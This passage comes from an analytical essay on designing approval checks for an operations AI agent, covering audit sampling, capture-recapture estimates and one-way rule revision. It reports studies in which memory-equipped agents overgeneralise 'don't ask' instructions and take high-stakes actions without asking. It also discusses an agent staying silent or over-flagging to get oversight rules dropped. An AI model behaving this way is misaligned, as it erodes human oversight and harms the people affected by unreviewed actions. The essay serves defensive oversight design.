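A failure can reveal an action that the agent didn't recognise as dangerous, which is where a new rule helps most, but outside a test people learn of the failure only after the damage. The agent raises a flag before it acts, but only about what it noticed. If one of the four unflagged revocations stops payroll, that incident is stronger evidence that a rule is needed than another correct flag would be.

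Zhang and colleagues also tell the drafting model that it may use evidence from attacks to restrict what the agent can do, but never to grant it a new permission. A similar limit would suit flags, which can help justify adding a criterion but shouldn't be enough to loosen an existing one.

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines records of what the agent did with outside feedback, the benchmark's official verdict after each task. The system revises its safety instructions, stored lessons, procedures, permission rules and policy for using a separate guard model's judgements as it goes. It removes task names and identifiers from what it learns to avoid rules that fit only one case.

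Over a stream of 1,024 tasks, 28.4% ended unsafely when the system stayed fixed, and 18.0% when it revised itself. The share of tasks completed rose from 43.8% to 75.2%, so the improvement didn't come from blocking more work. Retraining the guard model after the first 512 tasks cut unsafe outcomes to 14.0%. On 300 new tasks, with no further revisions, 7.7% of outcomes were unsafe, compared with 29.2% for another system that had learned from the same stream.

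The permission rules were only one of the parts that changed, so these results don't isolate their effect. The company also has no official verdict after every task, so it would have to rely on reviewers' answers and on incidents that somebody notices.

None of these three systems starts from an agent's flags about its own actions. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) comes closer, with an automated check that flags customers for compliance review. In one version, the system monitors the share of reviewed flags that were false alarms. If this share exceeds its earlier level by more than five percentage points for two periods in a row, the system searches for a revised check, which must pass a test before it replaces the old one. Waiting for a second period makes random variation less likely to trigger a change. But the flags concern customers, so they don't show how well an agent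 judges its own actions.

### Testing rules against invented tasks

A company that has no log yet can look for gaps by inventing tasks. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, did this for a fictional company with six departments. Each department had a ceiling, a list of the tools its agents could ever use. One model call, which was not given the list of permissions, wrote realistic employee requests, and another identified the permissions each request needed. This produced 600 tasks, and in 46 instances a task needed a permission outside its department's ceiling.

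Noyan compared each violation with the company policy and made five changes. Three expanded the ceilings:

- Engineering, Security and Data and Analytics gained permission to read email.
- Data and Analytics gained permission to fetch data from the internet.
- Finance gained access to the issue tracker.

The other two changes clarified the policy instead of granting access. Employees were to get customer data from the data warehouse rather than directly from the sales system, and the legal department was to route data-protection requests through Data and Analytics. After Noyan regenerated the tasks, three violations remained.

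The fall in violations from 46 to three shows that the ceilings and the tasks had become consistent with each other, but not that the new ceilings are safe. The revised policy also guided the new tasks, so some violations disappeared because the model stopped writing the requests that caused them. The evidence is all synthetic prompts and includes no agent flags or real failures. Noyan presents the result as a way to refine a policy, not as proof that the permission system works.

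The two clarifications are still useful for a company revising its approval rules. When the agent keeps flagging an action, the best response may be to change how people do the work. For example, if the payroll program had its own key that nothing else used, the agent would have less reason to revoke that key during other work.

Noyan also proposes an observe-only mode. Agents keep every tool their department's ceiling allows, and the system records each use that the full set of rules would have blocked. The idea comes from SELinux, a security system for Linux that can log violations before it enforces its rules. The company could use this mode to check whether a policy that worked on invented tasks also suits real ones.

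### Judgements that don't fit a rule

Even a good drafting procedure can't turn every judgement into a rule. VEPA describes each action with a fixed set of facts, such as the tool, the recipient and the sensitivity of the data. Its rules can cover a new attack that combines these facts in an unfamiliar way. But Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that if recognising the danger requires a fact outside the set, somebody has to add that fact before a rule can cover the attack.

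The narrower revocation rule has the same requirement, because the harness must be able to look up which programs have used a key. A rule about the sales-tax rate would need a record of which settings affect invoices. Some cases need a different kind of check. For one of the regulatory changes tested in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, adjusting the threshold or scope of the existing check could not express the new requirement.

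A model can supply some of the missing facts. VEPA and ActGov use one to interpret unstructured text before code applies the rules, for example to decide whether information came from a trusted source. This lets the rules cover more situations, but they can fail if the model misreads the situation or an attacker misleads it. Nguyen and colleagues limit their guarantees to what happens after this interpretation. If the company used such a rule as a fixed criterion, part of its fixed criteria would depend on a model's judgement.

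The main reply to the objection is that a disjunctive trigger doesn't need a rule for everything, because the agent can still flag what the rules leave out. After the company adopts the broad revocation rule, the agent flags eight of the ten consequential actions that remain uncovered. VEPA can similarly use a model to judge the actions its rules don't decide, though the model can't overrule an active rule. The rules ended up deciding between 80% and 89% of the actions in each benchmark. The policy format that Cheng and colleagues propose for companies also allows both rules and model judgment, since each criterion specifies how the system should evaluate it.

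This reply works only if the agent recognises the danger. The agent doesn't flag the two other actions, and it didn't flag the change to the sales-tax rate. If nobody can write a rule for an action like that, leaving it to the agent's judgement means it goes through without review.

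## Finding what both halves miss

In the company's log, the change to the sales-tax rate looks like any of the other 9,400 or so actions that ran without review. A reviewer examines an action only if a criterion matches it or the agent flags it, so reviews can't reveal an action that both missed. When errors are independent, the company knows of 94 consequential actions. Its trigger caught all 94, so the catch rate looks like 100%.

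The agent's apparent catch rate is also too high, because it flagged 80 of the 94 known cases (85%) but only 80 of all 100 real ones. In the dependent case, where both halves miss the same 15 actions, the company knows of only 85, so the agent's apparent catch rate rises to 94% while its true rate stays at 80%.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. They judge a screening test by comparing it with a more reliable one, such as a biopsy, but doctors mostly order biopsies for patients whose screening result was abnormal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients.

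| Imaging result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found disease | Estimated cases in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, imaging detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. The last column uses a correction by Begg and Greenes, which scales each row up to the whole group. With this correction, imaging detected 67 of about 117 cases, or 57%.

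The correction works only if nothing except the imaging result affected who had a biopsy. If doctors chose the 40 patients because they seemed ill, the other 360 would probably have less disease than the estimate assumes. For the same reason, a manager who reads only the odd-looking actions in a log can't scale up the result to the rest of the log. Until somebody examines some unreviewed actions, the company has no data for the second row.

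The estimate is also unstable when people find few misses. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected detection rate of 100%, because the researchers found no disease in the women they checked after a negative result. One case among those women would have cut the rate to 70%.

Researchers can easily overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg, who found that 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 had this bias without their authors recognising it.

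### Selective labels

Courts have a similar problem with bail, because they learn whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and co-authors also point out that judges may rely on information missing from the records. Two defendants with identical records may then differ in ways that affected both the judge's decision and the outcome.

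An agent's log can mislead in the same way. The agent flagged revoking the payroll key because it noticed that another program used it. An unflagged revocation with the same log entry may have been harmless, or the agent may have missed something. The reviewed revocation therefore doesn't show how dangerous the unreviewed one was.

Standard statistical corrections give more weight to reviewed cases of the kinds that are seldom reviewed. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), this requires every case to have some chance of review, which is rarely a reasonable assumption here. An edit that looks like a postcode correction has almost no chance of review, so there may be no reviewed examples to weight more heavily.

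Lakkaraju and co-authors get around part of the problem by using differences between judges. Lenient judges release more people, so more of their cases have known outcomes, and researchers can ask how a stricter rule would have handled them. The company could similarly run some sessions with a much lower flag threshold. The extra reviews would reveal some of what the agent normally misses, but not anything that even its most cautious version doesn't flag.

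The problem still affects AI. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system usually come from the decision process the system is supposed to improve.

### Apple tasting

Research on "apple tasting" examines how many mistakes a learner makes when it gets such one-sided feedback. The learner must taste or discard each apple, and finds out whether an apple was rotten only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) credits the first study of this problem to Helmbold and co-authors in 2000. For the operations company, sending an action to review corresponds to tasting.

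Suppose one of an unlimited number of action types is dangerous, and nobody knows which. A learner that always found out afterwards whether an action was dangerous would miss that type once and then recognise it. With one-sided feedback, the learner finds out only about the actions it reviews, so it could miss the same type every time. To avoid this, it has to review some actions that it believes are harmless.

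If it reviews a random share *p* of *T* such actions, it makes about *p* × *T* unnecessary reviews. It also lets the dangerous type through about 1/*p* times before a review happens to catch it, provided that the type keeps coming up. The sum of the two is smallest when *p* = 1/√*T*, which gives a total of

2√*T*

For 10,000 actions, *p* is 1%, which gives about 100 unnecessary reviews and 100 misses. Helmbold and co-authors proved a general bound that also gives a total of 200 in this case. Raman and colleagues proved that for problems of this kind, no learner can keep this total from growing in proportion to √*T*.

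In these results, a miss and an unnecessary review count as equally bad. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the best share to review is 10%, which results in about 1,000 unnecessary reviews and 10 misses.

One of Helmbold's algorithms tastes a random selection of the apples it would otherwise discard. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) applies this method separately to each type of action, and samples more heavily when some types are much more common than others. Random selection isn't strictly necessary for learning, since Chase and Mehalel devised a widely applicable learner without it in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024). But random selection makes the sample harder for an attacker to predict and lets the company estimate how many misses remain.

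### Estimating the total from the overlap

A company might be tempted to estimate the total number of consequential actions with capture-recapture instead of examining unreviewed actions. If the harness records both verdicts on every action, the company knows how many consequential actions each half caught and how many both caught, and it can estimate the total from these numbers. Ecologists developed the method for wildlife. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

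*Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) presents a version for proofreaders by the mathematician Pólya. If two proofreaders find *a* and *b* errors, and *c* of these are the same, the total is about

*a* × *b* / *c*

In the independent case, the rules catch 70 actions, the flags catch 80, and both catch the same 56. The agent therefore flagged 56 of the 70 actions the rules caught, or 80%. If the 80 actions it flagged are also 80% of all consequential actions, there must be 100 in total, which is correct. Subtracting the 94 known cases leaves 6 that both missed, which is also correct.

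The calculation assumes that the agent catches the same share of the actions the rules miss as of those the rules catch. The table holds both catch rates constant and changes only the overlap.

| Actual shared misses | Caught by both | Estimated total | Estimated shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 112 | 12 |
| 6 | 56 | 100 | 6 |
| 15 | 65 | 86 | 1 |
| 20 | 70 | 80 | 0 |

When the two halves share a blind spot, the capture-recapture estimate falls as the actual number of shared misses rises. In the dependent case, the agent flags 65 of the 70 actions that the rules catch (93%) but only 15 of the 30 that they miss. The formula applies the 93% rate to both groups, so it estimates about one shared miss instead of 15. A company relying on that estimate would be reassured even though both halves missed 15% of the actions.

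The company can sometimes correct for part of this. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists equal chances of detection as a condition of the method, and describes estimating groups separately when that condition fails. In the earlier example with 50 ordinary and 50 obscure actions, the criteria and the agent that has more trouble catching obscure actions miss the same nine actions. A single estimate gives only four, while separate estimates for each group add up to the correct nine. But this works only if the criteria and the agent catch actions independently within each group, and if the company knows how to divide the actions.

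Epidemiologists often have reason to expect different databases to miss the same cases. In France, according to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis often also notify the other databases. Epidemiologists need at least one more source to assess this dependence.

Even with more sources, the estimate depends on an assumption about the cases that no source recorded. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, point out that researchers can't use the data to test this assumption. Models that fit the recorded cases equally well can give arbitrarily different totals. If researchers can't justify any such assumption, they shouldn't publish an estimate.

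*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) covers nine sets of results from people and language models searching for relevant studies. Of the 316 studies confirmed as relevant, seven appeared in only one set, and each of those came from a human workflow. But the researchers confirmed relevance only for studies that at least one workflow had put forward, so they couldn't count relevant studies that every workflow had missed.

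### Audit samples

An audit sample is a random selection of actions that triggered no approval, which somebody examines afterwards. It makes independence true by design, because a random draw is equally likely to pick any unreviewed action, however it looked to the rules or the agent. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, use this idea to count cancer recurrences, combining hospital reports with a random sample of 200 patients. The estimated total is

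known cases + new cases in the sample / share sampled

In the dependent case, an audit of 20% of the unreviewed actions would find three of the 15 misses on average, and the estimate would be 85 + 3/0.2 = 100. The estimate can easily be off by about 8 in either direction by chance.

The results of a smaller sample depend much more on chance. The dependent trigger, whose true catch rate is 85%, sends 574 actions to review, including 489 false alarms. It leaves 9,426 unreviewed, of which 15 are misses. If the company audits 1,000 of the unreviewed actions, it could get any of the following results.

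| Misses found | Chance of this result | Estimated shared misses | Estimated catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 33% | 9 | 90% |
| 2 | 28% | 19 | 82% |
| 3 | 14% | 28 | 75% |

An audit that finds nothing doesn't prove that nothing is there. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give surgeons a simple rule for such results. If no complication has occurred in *n* operations, and *n* is above 30, the complication rate is below about

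3/*n*

at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the fact that if the true rate were 3/*n*, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no complications.

After 100 clean audits, the company can say only that fewer than 3% of unreviewed actions are misses, which could still mean more than 280 misses. Lowering that bound to 0.1% requires 3,000 clean audits, and there could still be about nine misses. At one minute each, 3,000 audits take 50 hours.

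With six shared misses, as in the independent case, 3,000 audits have only about a 10% chance of finding none. Finding one raises the bound to about 0.16%. With 15 shared misses, the audits would almost certainly find one or more, so the company could at least tell this trigger from a perfect one.

Audits need to be so large because misses are a tiny share of unreviewed actions. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives an identity that, in this setting, becomes

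share of unreviewed actions that are misses = share of all actions that are consequential × miss rate / share of actions left unreviewed

In the dependent case this is 1% × 15% / 94.3%, or about 1 in 630. If only 10 of the 10,000 actions were consequential and the error rates stayed the same, it would be about 1 in 6,300. The trigger would be no better at recognising consequential actions, so the company shouldn't use this figure to compare agents that do different work.

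The company can find more misses with the same number of audits by sampling some kinds of action more heavily. Suppose 2,000 of the unreviewed actions change a setting or a permission, and these include 12 of the 15 misses. Auditing 500 of them and 250 of the other unreviewed actions would find about three misses on average, compared with 1.2 from 750 audits spread evenly. To estimate the total, the company must then count each miss as one divided by the share of its group that was audited, so a miss from the less-sampled group would count as about 30. The company shouldn't stop sampling that group entirely, because any misses in it would go undetected again.

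All these figures assume that auditors recognise every consequential action they read. If they recognise only half, 3,000 clean audits support a bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. An auditor who sees a number changed in a settings table needs to know that invoices use that number to recognise that the change is consequential. Auditors have some advantages over a reviewer, since they can take their time and look at what happened next.

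### Planted cases, incident reports and a second model

Other ways to look for shared misses cost less, but each has a gap of its own.

| Method | What it fails to find |
|---|---|
| Audit sample | Misses outside the sample, and those the auditor doesn't recognise |
| Planted test cases | Types of action that nobody thought to plant |
| Incident reports | Misses that did no visible damage |
| Second model as auditor | Dangers that this model doesn't recognise either |

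To plant test cases, the company sets up consequential actions in a copy of its systems and counts how many trigger an approval request. It can choose how many to plant, so it doesn't have to read 630 actions to find one miss. Planting cases is also a good way to find tools that nobody connected to the approval function.

But the result depends heavily on which cases people choose. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted errors into scientific papers and asked AI systems to find them. In one setup, GPT-5.5 found 80% of one type of error and only 22% of another. A company that planted mostly the easy type would greatly overestimate how much its trigger catches. If the same manager writes the criteria and the test cases, they will probably leave the sales-tax rate out of both.

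Incident reports can reveal a type of danger that nobody had considered. However, most consequential actions turn out to be correct. If one in ten is wrong, the 15 shared misses cause only one or two incidents, and somebody still has to notice the damage and trace it to the agent. Drug regulators have a similar difficulty with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that official guidance advises against using such reports to calculate how common a side effect is.

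A second model could read all 9,426 unreviewed actions. If it marked 470 of them as suspect, including nine of the misses, a person checking those 470 would find about one miss per 52 actions, instead of one per 630. But six misses would remain among the other 8,956 actions, and only a random sample of those would reveal them.

Evidence on how well models do this kind of checking is mixed. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into a table of information about published studies and asked a model to check it. The model accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates and didn't notice swapped columns or rows. It also gave page numbers for two passages the researchers had made up. That test is more than a year old, and newer models may well do better.

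A more recent test suggests that telling an auditor model how many misses to expect can distort its results. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) compared models that were given the number of errors in a text with models that weren't. Having the number raised GPT-5.4's score for reporting the right number of errors from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for identifying the actual errors stayed at 0.20. If the company told an auditor model to expect 15 misses, the model might list about 15 actions whether or not they were the right ones.

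The methods can support each other. For example, the company could plant known consequential actions in the sample its auditors read. If the auditors recognise 16 of 20, the company can divide the number of real misses they find by 0.8 to estimate the total in the sample, although this correction is only as good as the choice of planted cases.

### When an audit comes too late

Because audits happen after the action, they are little help when the fixed criteria and the agent both miss a problem that happens only once. If the agent deletes the only copy of a database, an auditor who reads about it next week can't bring it back.

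Many types of action recur, though, so an audit can prevent the next loss and sometimes even the first. The agent might change tax settings correctly many times before it makes a mistake, and an auditor who reads any of those correct changes can see that this type of action needs review. Suppose one change in ten is wrong and the company promptly audits 10% of unreviewed actions. The chance that an auditor sees a correct change before the first wrong one is about 47%. If the company audits 30%, the chance is about 73%.

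This works only if someone acts on the finding, either by adding a criterion through the revision procedure or by giving the agent the information it lacked. For example, telling the agent that invoices use a particular setting may be enough for it to flag the next change to that setting.

The company could also hold a small random share of unflagged actions for review before they run. A sample of 1% would add about 94 requests to the reviewer's queue and delay some harmless actions. The reviewer could then stop any consequential action in the sample, but about 99% of those that both halves miss would still go ahead.

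## Relaxing the criteria, and who may do it

Flags and audits both give the company reasons to add criteria, but at some point the manager will want to drop one. The three criteria send 268 of every 10,000 actions to review. The agent flags only 62 of those, and the reviewer approves nearly all of the other 206. The manager might conclude that a criterion is too broad if the agent didn't flag the actions that criterion sent to review and the reviewer approved them.

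### The argument against counting silence

The case against loosening a rule on these grounds has three steps:

1. The fixed criteria exist for cases in which the agent's judgement fails.
2. The agent's silence is a product of that same judgement.
3. If silence can loosen the criteria, the agent controls the check on itself.

The first step is true of most rules but not of every action they match. Nobody set the $5,000 limit out of concern about the rent, which matches only because the rule looks at nothing but the amount. So some rules could be narrowed. But the absence of a flag doesn't show which ones, because the agent flags neither the rent nor a live table that it mistakes for an unused copy.

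The second step, if anything, overstates what a missing flag shows. An agent that knows about a rule may not flag an action the rule already covers, and a harness that stops checking once a rule matches never records a flag. In those cases, a missing flag doesn't even show that the agent considered the action harmless.

When the agent judges every action, the absence of a flag is some evidence that an action isn't consequential. Of all actions that match a criterion, 26% are consequential, compared with 7% of the matching actions that the agent didn't flag. But this average can hide a blind spot. Suppose three agents are compared on the rule for table deletions, which matches 40 actions, 14 of them consequential.

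| Agent | Consequential deletions flagged | Extra misses without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises every consequential deletion | 14 | 0 |
| Misses 20% at random | About 11 | About 3 |
| Takes every table for an unused copy | 0 | 14 |

The rule looks useless in the third agent's log, although that agent needs it most. If the operations agent were like the third agent, all 14 covered actions it missed would be table deletions. Removing the rule would then raise the shared misses from 6 to 20, and the trigger would catch no more than the agent's flags alone.

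In the third step, "controls" is too strong if a person makes the final decision and treats silence as one factor among several. The word also suggests intent, which the argument doesn't depend on. The third agent reports exactly what it believes, and its mistakes cause harm because they are systematic. An honest agent with scattered errors would flag some of the consequential deletions, so the manager would probably keep the rule. But the manager can't tell from silence alone whether an agent has a blind spot or had nothing to report.

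A company can reasonably relax rules written for a weak model when it adopts a better one, but a test is better evidence of improvement than an absence of flags. If the new model flags all 60 dangerous deletions that the company plants in a copy of its systems, its miss rate on deletions like those is probably below 5%. The company knows in advance which deletions are dangerous, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's own judgment.

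### What the reviewer's approval adds

Reviewers also approve many harmful requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests and 92% of legitimate ones. At those rates, if 10% of all requests are unsafe, about 6% of approved requests are still unsafe.

Participants did better with a prompt designed to show the consequences. They approved 24% of unsafe requests and 86% of legitimate ones, so an approval would lower the same chance to 3%. Most of the improvement seems to come from giving people more information. Participants who saw the same facts in a plain chronological log approved 33% of unsafe requests, and the difference from 24% could be due to chance.

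A reviewer who can see that the agent raised no flag may also be reassured by that. The approval then partly repeats the agent's judgement, so the approval and the missing flag aren't two separate pieces of evidence.

### What 300 harmless approvals show

Suppose the manager ignores silence and looks only at outcomes. The reviewer has approved 300 payments above $5,000, and all were harmless. By the surgeons' rule of 3/*n*, the harm rate could still be about 1%.

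Whether 1% is low enough depends on the stakes. In the earlier example with $10,000 at stake, a review was worthwhile whenever the chance of harm was above 0.04%. The company would need about 7,500 harmless payments to show that the rate is below 0.04%, but its three criteria together match only 268 actions in 10,000.

The bound is much weaker if the manager knows only that the reviewer rejected nothing. A reviewer who rejects 17% of harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, could approve 300 requests in a row even if about 6% were harmful. The count also has to restart when the company changes the model or the work, because the new payments may not resemble the old ones.

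Some published designs require far less evidence. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a scheme that scores how ready an agent is to hold authority. The scheme restricts the agent after a single large drop in the score but gives it more authority only after three consecutive good observations. Caution about giving more authority makes sense, but three observations are very few. If a good observation just meant a harmless action, an agent that did harm 10% of the time would pass 73% of the time. The paper describes its thresholds as design values, not calibrated ones.

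A good reason can justify relaxing a criterion without a long record. The manager doesn't have to wait 25 years for a record of 300 monthly rent payments. The company can exempt one payment of $5,400 a month to the landlord's saved account and require approval for any change to that account. Code can check the amount, the date and the account, so the exemption doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

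### One-way revision

These points suggest a one-way policy, in which the agent's flags can help justify adding criteria, but only evidence independent of the agent can justify removing them. This could be an audit by someone who hasn't seen the agent's verdicts, a test with known answers, or a change that makes the criterion unnecessary, such as giving the payroll program a key the agent has no permission to revoke.

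The case for treating adding and removing rules differently is that people notice an unnecessary rule more easily than a missing one. If the agent's flag leads the company to add an unnecessary rule, the reviewer gets pointless requests and can complain. But when the agent's lack of flags leads the company to remove a necessary rule, the actions run without review and the log looks cleaner than before.

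The main objection to only ever adding rules is that the extra requests would eventually exhaust the reviewer and make the company less safe. Suppose the company adds one narrow rule a month, each bringing 15 more requests per 10,000 actions. After a year, requests rise from 583 to 763 per 10,000 actions. Even if the new rules caught every remaining consequential action, the company whose reviewer tires would stop only 31% of harmful actions instead of 46%.

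One option is to give every new rule an expiry date, which the agent's flags can't influence. This works well for temporary risks, such as a month in which the company replaces all its keys. For a permanent risk, letting a rule lapse because nobody renewed it is hardly better than removing it because the agent raised no flags, since nobody has looked at any evidence. The company could instead require a decision about the rule on the expiry date, or keep applying the rule to a random fifth of the matching actions until somebody decides.

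Another option is to set a fixed budget of approval requests, so that adding a rule means narrowing or dropping another. The manager would rank rules by how many misses each prevents per request. When a rule catches an action that the agent did not flag and an independent auditor has judged consequential, that counts in the rule's favour, because the action would have gone through without it. The budget should cover only the fixed criteria. If it also covered the agent's flags, an agent that flagged more would leave fewer requests for the rules.

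The most direct reply is to remove rules after an audit. This can take much less work than counting harmless outcomes, because the auditor checks whether a mistake would have been serious rather than whether one happened. With 14 consequential actions among the 40 table deletions, an auditor who read ten at random would find at least one about 99% of the time, even if every deletion had been correct.

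### How people loosen rules now

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing shell commands to run without a prompt, and Anthropic says this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also says that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. Allowing Python is nearly as broad as allowing every command, because the agent can write any program and have Python run it. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with rules, so between about a quarter and a half of active users had such broad rules.

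Other habits had the same effect. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Trębacz and colleagues report the same habit inside OpenAI, where "a sizable minority" of Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no approvals or sandbox. They blame frustration with prompts about mundane network calls and simple scripts. Ignorance probably isn't the main explanation, since these users worked at the company that makes the tool.

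Users also tend to loosen the criteria as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give the agent more freedom. They may have learned when the agent is reliable, or they may have stopped checking.

Most products make it much easier to loosen permissions than to tighten them. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 production systems and found that only two had any way to narrow the agent's permitted scope after it had been widened. They propose letting users narrow it during a session and warning them when their "always allow" clicks have added up to a much wider scope.

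In some products, the agent helps write the looser rule. OpenAI's *Rules* explains that when Codex asks to run a command outside the sandbox, it may also propose a rule allowing similar commands in future. The user has to accept the rule, and OpenAI advises reading it carefully first. But the user sees the proposal while waiting for the agent to continue, which is a bad time to think about every future command the rule would allow.

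Claude Code has a built-in feature that works from past sessions instead. It scans up to 50 recent sessions and suggests allowing commands that appeared at least three times, according to Classmethod's *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve*. Three appearances are weak evidence, but the feature suggests only commands that read data and leaves out any that could run arbitrary code. This limits the harm from a bad suggestion, though an agent that can read a file may still pass on its contents.

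A company can also limit who may loosen which rules. In Codex, administrators can impose restrictive rules, and if several rules match a command, the strictest applies. A user's "allow" therefore can't cancel an administrator's requirement to ask for approval. Such limits matter because a tired reviewer benefits immediately from a looser rule. The operations company could let its reviewer propose changes and have the manager decide.

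### How "don't ask" spreads to later tasks

A user can also tell the agent to stop asking. In Claude Code, this doesn't change the permission rules, which are enforced by the software rather than the model, according to Anthropic's documentation. But it can change when the agent asks on its own initiative. Some systems are designed to adjust when the agent asks. *Let the Agent Do It?* mentions Hedwig, which uses developers' decisions and feedback to learn when a coding agent should seek their input.

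The agent may apply the lesson too widely. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues tested this in *The Memory Trap* (2026), using agents that keep notes between sessions. They gave each model 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file or revoking an unused access token. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with one of six versions of "you don't need to keep asking me", making 120 combinations of chore and reply per model. The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

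The agent then received a simulated high-stakes task in a new session, with the note loaded automatically. In 200 scenarios, half about coding and half about everyday life, inspecting the situation would reveal a reason to ask the user first. In another 100, nobody was available to ask, but an optional check would reveal the problem. A model rated the stakes at a median of 2 out of 10 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks.

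The table shows how often five models acted without asking in the 100 everyday-life scenarios. For comparison, some sessions loaded the full transcript of the chore instead of the agent's note.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Agent's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 34% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
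| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

All the lessons came from coding chores, but they affected everyday tasks about as much as coding tasks. The notes also made agents skip the optional checks, which wouldn't have interrupted anyone. Across both kinds of scenario, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely 66% to 81% of the time with notes and Opus 4.7 did so 35% to 58% of the time, compared with less than 1% without memory.

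Part of the problem is how agents write the notes. One note by Sonnet 4.6 said the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". A model that compared 599 notes with the original instructions rated 93% as broader. But editing the notes may not be enough, because even those rated fairly narrow led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. The transcripts also had an effect, even though they recorded exactly what the user had said.

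Liang and colleagues designed the scenarios to reveal harm, so the rates aren't estimates of how often agents act unsafely in ordinary work. They also tested mostly Claude models and used short, simulated tasks. Fable 5 was barely affected, which suggests the problem isn't inevitable.

The experiment shows how the operations company's agent could stop flagging many kinds of action that are as dangerous as before. Suppose the manager tells the agent not to ask about revoking a former employee's password, and its miss rate rises from 20% to 80% on all kinds of action. If the fixed criteria stay in place and errors are independent, the number of actions missed by both the criteria and the agent rises from 6 to 24. If the company also removes criteria because the agent no longer flags the actions they catch, that number could reach 80.

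### Proposing and approving in AllPath

An agent can suggest changes to its own rules without being able to adopt them. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trading agent that has worked this way since August 2026, using simulated money at live market prices. Each strategy is a file containing the reason for an investment, the trading rules, an authorisation level that determines whether orders need approval, and a status that determines whether the system monitors the strategy.

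Every night the agent reviews its day and may propose changes to the reasons and the trading rules, but it has no tool for approving anything. Code rejects any proposal that would change the authorisation level or the status, and only the operator can change the caps on orders, so the agent can't give itself more permission.

For the first two and a half weeks, the operator decided on every nightly proposal, approving four and rejecting two. One of the approved proposals fixed a limit on holding size that had no effect because it had been written as a percentage instead of a decimal. Both rejected proposals would have bought shares near the market price after a rise, and one would also have raised the limits on holding size. Both passed every check in the code, but the operator rejected them because he expected prices to fall back, which the code could not assess.

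The operator then switched off approval for the nightly changes, partly because his decisions had taken a median of 8.8 hours. Over the next five weeks, 56 revisions took effect automatically and the code rejected none. Some tightened the strategies and others loosened them. Four moved a stop-loss (a price at which the system sells to limit a loss) closer to the market price, and five moved one further away. The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added during this period, after a median of eight days. Zhang points out that a removal doesn't prove the rule was wrong.

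Taking eight days to correct a bad change to the approval criteria may be acceptable for simulated trades, but a company could lose a database in that time. AllPath still kept a safeguard that would require approval again if the account lost more than a set share of its value, and only a person could lift that requirement. The account never lost that much, so the safeguard remains untested.

The study covers one operator, who is also an author, and the market changed between the two periods, so it can't show which arrangement was safer. It does show that rules can stop working without anybody deciding to relax them. Four strategies stayed in draft status for days with their stop-losses inactive, while every screen displayed them normally. Zhang's fix was a permanent "not monitored" label, which would also suit an approval rule that somebody has switched off.

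### Flagging to shape the rules

An agent that knew how the company used its flags could, in principle, choose when to flag in order to change the rules. It might stay silent about certain actions so that the company would drop the criteria covering them. Or it might raise so many flags that the reviewer stopped reading carefully or the manager gave up on approval altogether. The agent could end up doing this without planning to. If silence led to fewer rules, and the agent finished more tasks as a result, training that rewarded finished tasks could favour silence.

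One-way revision removes the agent's reward for staying silent, because the agent can't get a rule removed by not flagging. It doesn't prevent excessive flagging, which could still tire the reviewer or lead the company to add useless rules. Separate queues and budgets limit that damage whether the agent is scheming, badly trained or too cautious.
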